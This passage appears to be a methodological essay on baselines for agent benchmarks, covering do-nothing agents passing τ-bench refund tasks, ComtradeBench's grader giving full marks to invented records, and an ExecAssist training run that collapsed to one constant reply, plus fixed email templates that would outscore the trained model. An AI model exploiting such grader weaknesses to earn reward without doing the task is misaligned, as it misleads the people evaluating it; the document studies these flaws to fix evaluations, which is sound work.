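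Some forbidden requests have no permitted alternative. For these, the grader could require text that explains the refusal, although an agent that outputs the whole policy document might pass a simple text check. The grader could also require the agent to look up the reservation before declining. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports both the pass rate on τ²-bench and the share of a task's expected actions that the agent carried out. The second measure would expose inaction on any task whose expected actions include a lookup.

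A stricter option is to pair each forbidden refund with a nearly identical task in which the ticket is refundable, and give a reward only if the agent handles both correctly (a gated reward). The do-nothing agent fails the permitted refund and an agent that refunds everything fails the forbidden one, so both score 0 on the pair. This requires a second set of tasks and lowers scores for all agents. A model that gets each task right 70% of the time, independently, would pass only 49% of the pairs.

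Zhu and colleagues published more general advice in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has separate parts for the tasks, the grading and the reporting of results, and a benchmark gets 1 or 0 for each item. τ-bench failed these items, among others:

- The grader should resist an agent that lists every possible answer.
- Required text should be complex enough to prevent guessing.
- Target states should be complex enough that trivial changes can't reach them.
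- The results should include a baseline that doesn't use AI, such as human experts.
- The results should include a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The item on target states identifies the weakness in τ-bench but doesn't show how to fix it, because the right response to a forbidden refund is to leave the database unchanged, however complex the database is. The item on trivial agents is much easier to satisfy, and following it would have revealed the problem before release.

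The checklist was more directly useful for CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its grader counted one type of attack as successful whenever a SLEEP command appeared in the database log, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%, and they changed the check.

They also give a sample report for BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, to show what good reporting would look like. In it, a do-nothing agent scores 0%, which they interpret as "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". That interpretation is too strong, because the same report estimates that 11.65% of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. The 0% score shows that BIRD gives no credit for inaction, but it can't show that the reference queries are correct.

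### A cleaned set of airline tasks

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The researchers removed tasks with wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous instructions, or past dates that make the request impossible. The 13 agents on its leaderboard score between 32.1% and 83.1% and average 62%, compared with 44% for the 13 agents on the original tasks.

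*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives a similar account, with 25 faulty tasks instead of 24. Nine were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raises the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which the paper interprets as capability that the faulty tasks had hidden.

Neither Princeton leaderboard includes a do-nothing score. The 24 tasks removed as faulty could include all 19 that inaction passes or none of them, so inaction could pass anywhere from 0% to 73% of the clean set.

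A do-nothing agent probably passes a large share of the valid tasks. Several of the errors Princeton lists are in answer keys that require a database change, such as a booking with the wrong passenger details or a cancellation that the policy forbids. A do-nothing agent always failed those tasks, so removing them raises its pass rate. In 13 of the 25 tasks that the log-analysis paper classifies as valid, the simulated customer has instructions to push the agent to violate the policy. If the correct outcome in all 13 is an unchanged database, with no required text, a do-nothing agent passes at least 52% of the valid tasks.

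Part of the improvement after cleaning may therefore come from a larger share of tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Running the do-nothing agent on the clean set would measure that share.

### Later versions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer as well as act itself. An agent that does nothing should do badly there, because most troubleshooting tasks presumably start with a fault that somebody must fix. *Think Before You Act* (2026) identifies giving up too early as the main failure in this domain.

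τ²-bench's airline domain still has 50 tasks, and the score still depends on the final database and the required communication. An agent that does nothing could therefore still pass a task with a forbidden refund and no required text. The evaluator gives 0 unless the agent or the customer ends the conversation, so an agent can pass by ending it at once but fails if it stays silent until its turns run out.

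*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trained controllers to choose an agent's next action and compared them with the best fixed action. The controllers chose that same action in all 6,771 decisions because of how the researchers had measured each action's value. The researchers copied an episode partway through, forced one action, and continued for a fixed number of turns. Copies that ran out of turns scored 0. Handing the customer over to someone else ends the conversation, so it was the only action that could score above 0. The paper concludes that the result is not evidence of whether the controllers can choose well. Without the fixed-action baseline, the researchers could have mistaken the controllers' scores for learned judgement.

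τ²-bench appears to have no published do-nothing score. Anyone with the task files could get a close estimate without running a model, by counting the tasks that require neither a database change nor any text.

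## ComtradeBench: a script that nearly ties the best models

*ComtradeBench*, the project's own page, describes a test of whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable web service. The test runs on OpenEnv, the framework that HallucinationGuard-Env also uses. A script with no language model came within one point of the best models on the test's leaderboard, even though the task requires much more activity than τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent can beat a model by doing nothing.

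A team called MateFin entered ComtradeBench in a contest for OpenEnv environments and placed second, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). In September 2026 the benchmark's developers, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, published an audit of it (the same audit that found five τ-bench retail tasks an empty run can pass). They concluded that the script nearly tied the best models because of how they had built the test.

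### The task and the published scores

The agent has three tools. The first returns the task and the request limit, the second fetches one page of records, and the third submits the finished data with a summary (the metadata) and a log of the run. The simulated service generates its records and faults from the task's name and a random seed, so the correct answer is always known.

One of the ten tasks has 25 records spread over three pages, and some records appear more than once. The agent must fetch every page, keep one copy of each record and submit the result. In other tasks, the service temporarily rejects requests, changes the order of records between calls, or mixes in totals rows that would inflate the data if the agent kept them. In the ninth task, the faults get worse as the agent progresses, and the tenth halves the request limit.

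The grader gives up to 100 points, which the environment divides by 100 to get the reward.

| System | Tasks 1–8 | Task 9 | Task 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot V1-128k) | 97.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Script, no language model | 96.5 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 | 93.2 |
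| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 18.7 | 95.7 | 89.3 |

The project's page interprets the script's score as a sign that the environment is "well-calibrated and solvable". A high score from a script shows that the task can be solved, but it also raises the question of what the models add. Kimi and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same score, to one decimal place, on all ten tasks. The page attributes this to the best models reaching the top of the scale, but such exact agreement also suggests that something the two models shared produced the scores.

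Only task 9 separated the systems by much, and it was weak evidence for the page's claim that GPT-5 reasons well but executes badly. When the developers reran Llama on the same seed, it scored 97.5 instead of 18.7, which would raise its ten-task average to about 97.2 and move it from last place to level with Qwen. The audit attributes an earlier 21-point gap on this task to the surrounding program, the use of a single seed, and a slow reasoning model reaching a step limit.

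### The program around the model

A harness, or scaffold, is the program that connects a model to its tools. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures. One builds the text the model sees, one carries out the model's action and collects the result, and one decides when to stop. Under this definition, an agent is a model combined with a harness, so a benchmark score always measures the combination.

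ComtradeBench's original harness made all five decisions that Zhang and colleagues say determine whether a run succeeds: which page to fetch, whether to retry after a fault, which duplicates to drop, which totals rows to drop, and what to submit. When they later ran seven models through it on the 25-record task, all seven submitted byte-identical files on each of five seeds.

The project's page had already noted that the agent loop retries failed requests mechanically, and that the two tasks about temporary faults actually test whether the model's log mentions the retries. A version of Kimi with an 8,000-token context window scored 12 points lower on each of those tasks than the 128,000-token version. The harness had still retried the requests, but the record of the retries had dropped out of the shorter context before the model could log them.

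The harness affects scores on other benchmarks too, though usually less than on ComtradeBench, an extreme case in which the model had almost no effect on the score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares public entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and finds that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with one harness and 49.6% with another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares complete harnesses across models and, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), found that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of harness. *Finding the Right Fit* also cites an analysis in which scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

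Giving one decision back to the models still didn't separate their scores. Zhang and colleagues built a version in which the harness did everything except choose between retrying a failed request and skipping the page. Three models ran 120 episodes in total and never skipped, so all three retrieved the same average share of the records, 0.832.

### Canned submissions

A canned submission is a prepared answer that an evaluator sends straight to the grader, whereas a heuristic baseline has to act in the environment to produce its answer. Because the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong with a canned submission, any credit it gets is evidence about the grader alone.

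Zhang and colleagues prepared three submissions for a task with 2,345 records. One contained no records. Another contained 2,345 invented records with the right fields, plausible values and identifiers that matched no real ones. The third contained the true records. All three came with the same orderly log and with metadata that gave the correct number of rows.

| Category and what it was meant to measure | Maximum | Empty file | Invented records | Correct records |
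|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the expected records and values | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Completeness: no missing records | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness: correct handling of faults | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Efficiency: few requests | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Data quality: no duplicates or totals rows | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Observability: a clear log | 10 | 4.33 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.648 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
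| F1 against the true records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row applies F1 to whole records. The grader never compared the records with the true ones. It checked only the form of the data and what the agent reported about it, so an empty file got full marks for having no missing records.

The grader halved the points for efficiency and observability if correctness fell below 70% of its maximum. The empty file got 60% for correctness, so this rule lowered its reward from 0.767 to 0.648. The invented records got full marks for correctness, so the rule didn't lower their reward.

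A submission with correct records could also score lower than an empty file. In a test on the 25-record task, correct records scored 0.980, and misreporting their metadata lowered the score by 0.398. If that drop is measured from 0.980, the submission with misreported metadata scored 0.582, compared with 0.645 for an empty file.

The breakdown also explains the models' lead over the script. On five of the ten tasks, the script scored 98.0 and Kimi 98.7. A prewritten submission with the correct records scores 98.67, losing points only for its log. In *ComtradeBench*, an earlier version of the project's page, MateFin attributes the language model's advantage to its more informative logs. A slightly better log is enough to account for the whole 0.7-point gap.

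Normalising the scores can't fix these results, because the grader doesn't distinguish invented records from correct ones. A policy that submits invented records lacks the skill being tested, so its score of 0.987 on the 2,345-record task sets the floor. Correct records also score 0.987, which sets the oracle score. The formula divides by the difference between the two, which is zero, so the normalised score is undefined.

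The same ceiling affected training. When the developers tried to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, it averaged 0.987 in the first iteration, and the attempts in each group earned almost the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Under a training-curve heading, the earlier version of the page reported that average reward beat the script in six of eight iterations. Untrained models could already beat the script, so that result did not show that training had improved the model.

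Zhang and colleagues also sent canned submissions to two other graders. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks whether a model writes the right call to a tool. On 400 of its entries, the grader accepted every correct call and rejected every altered, invented or empty one. GAIA's grader accepted five correct answers and five reformatted versions of them, and rejected five plausible but made-up answers. Zhang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks in all, five of them only by reading the source code, and found that only ComtradeBench mainly graded form.

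Several kinds of canned submission are needed because graders fail in different ways. On ComtradeBench, invented records exposed the grader's fault. A tester who sent only an empty file and a correct one would have seen the correct one score higher and might have missed the problem. On τ-bench, an empty run was enough to expose the fault. Graders that use a language model, such as ToolBench's, can't be checked without running that model.

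### Swapping the harness and the grader

Zhang and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment on the 25-record task to separate the two faults. They ran seven models with the original harness and again with a thin one that left all five decisions to the model. They scored every run with both the original grader and F1 against the true records. Each figure below is an average over five seeds.

| Harness | Model | Original grader | F1 |
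|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Thin | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Thin | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Thin | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Thin | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Thin | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Thin | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Thin | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The seven models submitted identical files, so even a perfect grader would have to give them identical scores, and replacing only the grader would not change the ranking. Those scores would also be misleadingly reassuring, because the files were correct and every model would receive full marks for work the harness did.

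Replacing only the harness spreads out the scores but ranks the models incorrectly. The original grader scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above GPT-5, although both submitted perfect data in every run. It gives Llama 0.523, only 0.245 less than GPT-5, for submissions with no correct records. Because the scores range from 0.000 to 0.948, a reader who saw nothing else would conclude that the repaired benchmark worked.

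The experiment covers one task with five runs per cell, so it can't rank the models reliably. But the identical files and the full marks for invented records are faults in the code that don't depend on chance, so establishing them doesn't take many runs.

### Scores after both repairs

The main results after both repairs cover eight models, each run on five tasks with ten seeds per task. The "worst run" column gives the lowest F1 among a model's 50 runs. The first column repeats the model's published score, if there was one. Published scores are based on ten tasks and a different measure, so they aren't directly comparable with the new results.

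| Model | Published score | Mean F1 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.805 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-5 by four points on the published leaderboard, but it never made a valid submission without the harness's help. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have nearly the same mean score, but GPT-5 failed completely in one of its 50 runs, while Haiku never scored below 0.787.

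Zhang and colleagues describe the two open models' zeros as a failure to submit the data, not as evidence of how well the models handle faults or duplicates. The thin harness requires a model to write out every cleaned record in one call to the submission tool. Llama submitted an empty list, although the version with only the retry decision had shown that it could fetch records.

They had to exclude one task for a related reason. Its 750 records take about 54 tokens each to write, so a full submission needs about 40,000 tokens. The models were limited to 6,000 or 12,000, so even a perfect model could have written only 15% or 30% of the records, which caps F1 at 0.26 or 0.46. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.043 on the task. Moving work from the harness to the model had made the task require long exact copying, which the benchmark was never meant to test.

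On the 25-record "duplicates" task, GPT-4o failed only when it didn't correct a wrong page number. The service numbers its pages from 1, but GPT-4o always requested page 0 first, which the service rejected. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o then requested page 1, fetched everything and removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the rejected request four or more times, gave up, and submitted an empty file with an accurate log. The service may be partly responsible, because its rejection carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault.

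These results come from one domain, simulated trade data, and the best models already get perfect scores on two of the five tasks. The same developers designed the faulty benchmark and its repair. The results are good evidence that the original leaderboard was wrong, but weaker evidence for the new ranking, especially among the four models whose means lie between 0.92 and 0.98.

### A rule as the control in an experiment

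Zhang and colleagues also used simple rules to test a claim about model behaviour. They had preregistered a prediction that faults that worsen during a run would hurt agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. One condition raised the severity from 0 to 1, while the other held it at 0.6, the first condition's average. Each model ran 20 matched pairs of episodes.

The first run used the harness that left only the retry decision to the model, and it showed no difference. The second run followed the registered plan, with the thin harness and the original grader. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower with rising faults (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023), which met the registered criterion for success. But the records it submitted were equally accurate in both conditions, so the whole effect came from parts of the grader unrelated to the records.

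In an exploratory follow-up, they added a limit of eight requests for five pages and, in the rising condition only, removed three requests partway through. They measured coverage, the share of records fetched, and defined the penalty as coverage under constant faults minus coverage under rising faults. A second version allowed ten requests, which left two to spare after the cut.

| Policy | Penalty with no spare requests | Penalty with two spare requests |
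|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 0.096 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Always skip | −0.014 | −0.014 |

The request limit explains the penalties in the first column. After the cut, the agent has five requests for five pages, so a fault loses it one page whether it retries or skips. Retrying leaves it one request short for a later page, and skipping loses the current one. The always-retry rule has no reasoning that stress could disrupt, yet its penalty is larger than any model's. Without that baseline, the first column would look like a weakness that the three models share.

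An evaluator can use a rule as a control by running it in both conditions of an experiment. Since the rule doesn't change, any difference in its score comes from the conditions. The evaluator then needs to look to a model's decisions only to explain how the model's change in score differs from the rule's.

The second column shows one such departure. With two spare requests, the always-retry rule lost little, but Llama still lost 0.043. Under constant faults, Llama and the rule both had coverage of 0.832. Under rising faults, Llama's coverage was 0.789 and the rule's was 0.817, because Llama skipped five pages when it had enough spare requests to retry them. This is a plausible sign of excessive caution, but the effect is small, and Llama's penalty was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

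The choice of rule matters as much for a control as for a baseline. The always-skip rule showed no penalty because it did badly in both conditions, with coverage of about 0.70. If it had been the only control, the models would still have appeared responsible for their losses. The always-retry rule was the better match because the models had retried every time when retries were free.

A model can also match a rule's result without following the rule. A third rule, which took the remaining requests into account, had the same penalty as GPT-5, 0.063, with the same interval. But it skipped 12 pages over the 40 episodes and GPT-5 skipped 13, so their decisions differed.

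### What a tie with a script can mean

The script's score of 96.8 was a good reason to investigate ComtradeBench, but it was not enough to identify the fault. The near-tie has at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause | How to check | Result for ComtradeBench |
|---|---|---|
| The grader can't see the difference | Submit invented answers | Invented and correct records both earned 0.987 |
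| The harness does the work | Compare what different models submit | Seven models submitted identical files |
| The task is easy to program | Score a script's output against the true answer | Fixed rules reached an F1 of 1.000 on the 25-record task |
| The models are no better than the script | Use a thin harness and a sound grader | F1 ranged from 0.000 to 0.974 |

The third result comes from the two-by-two experiment. The original harness made every decision by fixed rules, and its files were perfect, so a programmer can solve that task without a language model. The easy task was therefore one of the three causes, and repairing the harness and the grader did not make it harder for a script.

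Zhang and colleagues don't report the script's F1 on the repaired benchmark. The script would probably tie with the best models on the 25-record task and might beat them on others. Such a tie would mean something different from the original one, because the script has the relevant skill in a narrow form. Its author knew that the service repeats records and wrote code to remove them, so its score can't serve as the floor. Submitting an empty file or a file of invented records takes none of that skill, and both score 0 on the repaired benchmark.

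## ExecAssist: a training run that settled on one constant answer

Evaluators write most constant policies by hand, but training can also turn a language model into one, as it did with the models that learned to refuse every question. A small model trained to handle an executive's inbox also settled on a single reply, which scored about 0.2 whatever the inbox contained.

DevanshuDon (2026), in *ExecAssist*, describes the environment, an entry in an OpenEnv hackathon in April 2026. All the results are self-reported. The model sees one to three emails, a calendar and a contact list. It returns one action, which consists of an email reply, a choice (book, reschedule, decline or propose alternatives) and the details of a meeting. The grader scores three components from 0 to 1 and adds them up with these weights:

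| Task | Situation | Email quality | Scheduling | Conflict handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One request, plenty of free time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Medium | One request for a time that is taken | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hard | Three competing requests, one urgent | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

It then subtracts penalties, such as 0.30 for a very short email and 0.40 for a booking without meeting details. The reward is additive, so a polite email earns something even if the meeting is at the wrong time.

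DevanshuDon trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and measured its average score before and after each of two runs.

| Task | Before first run | After first run | Before second run | After second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.493 | 0.200 | 0.345 | 0.995 |
| Medium | 0.348 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.745 |
| Hard | 0.331 | 0.186 | 0.249 | 0.737 |

### The collapse

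A companion post, *Teaching a 0.5B Model to Be an Executive Assistant*, describes the first run. The training reward moved between 0 and 0.4 for seven steps, then fell and stayed at 0.14 for the remaining 38 steps. According to the post, the model had converged on a single response that scored exactly 0.2 on any input.

The figures fit this description only roughly. The hard task averaged 0.186, and a reply that always earned 0.2 would have kept the training reward at 0.2 rather than 0.14. A mix of replies could explain the lower reward, for example if 70% of the sampled replies earned 0.2 and the rest earned nothing. The post doesn't include the reply.

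The collapse to one constant reply looks more like a failure of optimisation than reward hacking, with large updates based on a few noisy samples making the model worse. Reward hacking would have raised the reward, but the constant reply scored much lower than the untrained model's average of 0.39. The post says the model stopped trying riskier replies because "variance was punishing it", but GRPO, the training algorithm, has no penalty for variance as such.

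### Why GRPO can stay at a bad answer

GRPO's comparison within each group saves memory, as Tunix's *GRPO Demo* explains, because an older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. With G replies in a group, the advantage of reply i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and the update is proportional to the sum of Aᵢ∇log π(replyᵢ). In practice, programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The first ExecAssist run used groups of four, so three kinds of group are worth comparing.

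| Rewards in the group | Mean | Advantage of a 0.2 reply | Advantage of the other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.15 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.375 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

In the first group, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. The algorithm compares replies only with each other, so the update doesn't reflect that 0.9 was possible. If all four replies had earned 0.9, the update would also be zero.

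The second group shows how a model can settle on the constant reply. As long as some replies still fail completely, the constant reply scores above average, so training makes it more likely. The third group shows how the model can move away from it. Training strongly favours the better reply, but the model has to sample that reply first. If one reply in 1,000 is better, a group of four contains one about 0.4% of the time and a group of eight about 0.8%.

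A penalty for moving away from the starting model can help here. The penalty is usually a weight β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so it still pulls the model back towards its original variety of replies when every advantage is 0. Che and colleagues' analysis of refusal suggests that this pull fades as the other replies become very unlikely, so the penalty should be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

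### The second run

DevanshuDon reloaded the original weights and changed four settings:

| Setting | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Replies per group | 4 | 8 |
| Passes over the training data | 1 | 3 |
| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | None | 0.1 |

Since all four changed at once, we can't tell from the two runs which change prevented another collapse. The post calls the KL penalty critical, but the project's documentation also calls the learning rate critical. Results from a much larger model give some evidence for the learning rate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used the second run's learning rate and group size without a KL penalty, and none of their four runs triggered their checks for collapse.

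The second run's gains are too large to be sampling noise. The evaluation used ten replies per task. On the easy task, the trained model's replies scored between 0.95 and 1.0, while the untrained model's scored between 0 and 0.65. The model learned to earn more reward, but these scores don't show whether it learned to read the inbox.

### What a fixed template would score

DevanshuDon did not report a heuristic baseline, and the published grader is unusually easy for one to satisfy. Out of 1 point for email quality, the grader gives:

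- 0.15 for thanking the sender
- 0.10 for a greeting and a closing
- 0.15 for at least 20 words
- 0.10 for no more than two question marks
- 0.10 for avoiding phrases such as "can't" and "impossible"
- up to 0.40 from an LLM judge, which sees the reply but not the email it answers

None of these depends on what the sender wrote. The scheduling score checks that the action includes a meeting, that the meeting doesn't overlap with an existing one, that it falls between 9:00 and 17:00, and that it lasts between 15 minutes and two hours. The documentation mentions a check that all participants are included, but the code doesn't include it. The code doesn't check the day either, so a half-hour meeting at 10:00 on a Sunday in 2030 gets the full scheduling score.

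The conflict score gives 0.4 for choosing to propose alternatives or reschedule, 0.2 for each of up to two alternatives, and 0.2 if the email contains a word from a short list. It doesn't check whether the alternatives are free. The list includes "conflict" and "scheduled", so an email that only confirms a booking can receive the 0.2 meant for noticing a clash.

A constant policy could therefore return this email to every sender: "Hello, thank you for your message. That time has a conflict, so I have suggested two other times below. Please choose whichever suits you best. Kind regards, Alex." It would attach the Sunday meeting and any two alternatives. A second constant policy could always book the Sunday meeting and use the word "scheduled". The table shows the scores both policies would receive under the published code.

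| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, as reported | 0.995 | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Always propose alternatives, nothing from the judge | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| Always propose alternatives, full marks from the judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Always book, full marks from the judge | 1.000 | 0.720 | 0.769 | 0.830 |

The first template beats the trained model's average even if the judge awards it no points. The second scores within 0.04 of the trained model on every task. The second training run may therefore have replaced a bad constant answer with a good one. The trained model's scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 on the medium task, so its replies were not identical, but small changes in wording or in the number of alternatives could produce that spread.

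The tasks would also have made a constant answer easy to learn. DevanshuDon collected 90 inboxes from the running environment for training, 30 per task. According to the documentation, the environment randomises the inboxes, but the published code generates every inbox from the same seed. If the environment ran this code at the time, the training set contained only three different inboxes, each repeated 30 times. Even different seeds would change only the names, topics and similar details, leaving the existing meetings at the same times.

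These template scores are calculations, and the reported results may have come from a different grader. Training used a version of the scoring that didn't call a judge. Without a judge, the published code uses a simple length rule that caps the easy task at 0.94, yet nine of the trained model's ten easy replies scored 1.0. The final scores also average 0.826, while the training reward averaged 0.648 in the last quarter of the run. Running both templates through the grader that produced the 0.995 would show what they score under it. To test whether the trained model reads the calendar, one could move the existing meetings and see whether its bookings move too.

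DevanshuDon argues that the penalties stopped the model from cheating during training, and credits the stock-phrase detector with removing replies like "Thank you for your email. I'll check the calendar and get back to you." But this reply contains none of the five phrases in the published detector, and it is long enough to avoid the penalty for short emails. Without a judge, it would earn 0.71 for email quality.

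*Teaching an LLM to Explore* (Alshehri, 2026) did report a simple rule, and it shows how much doing so can change the interpretation of results. Alshehri trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose which documents to open before answering a question. The rule opened the document whose title shared the most distinctive words with the question, then returned that title as the answer.

| Policy | F1 on 200 questions | Average training reward |
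|---|---|---|
| Title-matching rule | 0.246 | None |
| Model before RL | 0.142 | None |
| Run 1, with a bonus for opening relevant documents | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| Run 2, without the bonus | 0.154 | 0.067 |
| Run 3, also rejecting replies that describe the model's actions | 0.172 | 0.056 |

The third run is a 21% improvement over the model before RL, but it is still well below the rule. Alshehri points out that many correct answers in this dataset are article titles, which suits the rule but also means a policy can earn a good share of the reward without combining the two documents that each question is supposed to require.

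### The untrained model as a control

The title-matching rule shows how much of the task can be done without reading. To find out what training added, a developer also has to score the untrained model, preferably with the same prompts and grader and enough samples. In ExecAssist, the untrained model's easy score fell from 0.493 in one run to 0.345 in the next, although both runs were supposed to start from the same weights.

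Chance could explain that single drop. If a single reply's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and both measurements used ten replies, the difference has a standard error of 0.09. But the scores fell on all three tasks, and the average drop of 0.117 is more than twice its standard error of about 0.05. DevanshuDon may have changed the prompt or the grader between the runs.

The choice of starting score greatly changes the percentage improvement but barely affects the normalised score. The documentation reports a 188% improvement on the easy task, from 0.345 to 0.995. Starting from 0.493, the improvement would be 102%. The normalised score is 0.99 from either starting point if the untrained score replaces the floor and the maximum is 1.

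A larger untrained model is a weaker control. DevanshuDon reports that the trained model beat Nemotron 120B, which is 240 times larger and averaged 0.337. The first template would also beat that score easily. The untrained 0.5B model did too, averaging 0.391 in the first measurement, which makes it doubtful that 0.337 measures Nemotron's ability to read a calendar. Nemotron ran through a different script, whose sample output shows one reply per task, and it may have lost points because of the required format.

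Hackathon teams had little incentive to look into such differences. Another OpenEnv developer, nihalaninihal, writes in the project plan *Phase 5* that training only has to show improvement and that a reward increase of 0.1 counts. The reward for ExecAssist's untrained model changed by more than that on two of its three tasks.

### Training on random rewards

Comparing a model's score before and after training shows that training changed it, but not that the reward's content caused the change. The model may have needed only practice with the prompts, or a push towards habits it already had. To test this, a developer can repeat the training with random rewards. The tasks and number of updates stay the same, but the rewards carry no information about which replies are good.

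Training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though the advantages are unrelated to the replies and the updates might be expected to average to zero. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, once with rewards for correct answers and once with random ones, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points, about three quarters as much, with random ones.

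The effect was much weaker in Llama and OLMo 2 models, which improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. The review describes three competing explanations.

The first is clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one update can change a reply's probability. The limits can affect likely and unlikely replies differently, so random updates no longer cancel out exactly. Clipping could then reinforce the model's existing tendencies. Shao and colleagues pointed to the model's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which worked well on these problems.

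The second explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If this explanation is right, random rewards were helping the model recall answers.

The third explanation is that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from, and that the outcome depends on how strong the starting model is. This would explain later reports of gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads its probability over different replies. It also notes that the Qwen team acknowledged possible contamination in its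 technical report.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. A later experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the starting model matters. It trained two versions of the same model on the same replies and the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The paper also replaced the questions with random tokens, and accuracy after training depended heavily on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. The paper interprets random-reward training as a measure of what a model can already reach without feedback about correctness.

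A random-reward control is useful to a developer whichever explanation is right. If random rewards produce a gain of 21 points and the real reward produces 29, that is evidence that the real reward contributed about 8. ExecAssist had no such control. Random rewards seem unlikely to have raised the easy score to 0.995, but they might have raised it somewhat, for example if the untrained model often broke the required format and training made it use its most common format more consistently.

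### A study with a random-reward control

Kirouane and Petrocheilos included this control in a study of models that reason in Greek. Their starting model, which they had fine-tuned from a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of Greek questions and put the answer into its reasoning on 3.53%. They wanted to fix both problems and to have the model reason in English about a Greek question when a user asked it to.

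They trained four copies on the same questions, with the same seed and number of steps, and changed only the reward. Before training, they committed to withdrawing any result that the random rewards also produced.

| Reward | No answer line | Answer in reasoning | Obeys "reason in English" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 73.7 |
| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 74.0 |
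| Correct answer, format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus matching the question's language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 77.2 |
| The same, plus obeying language instructions | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 77.0 |

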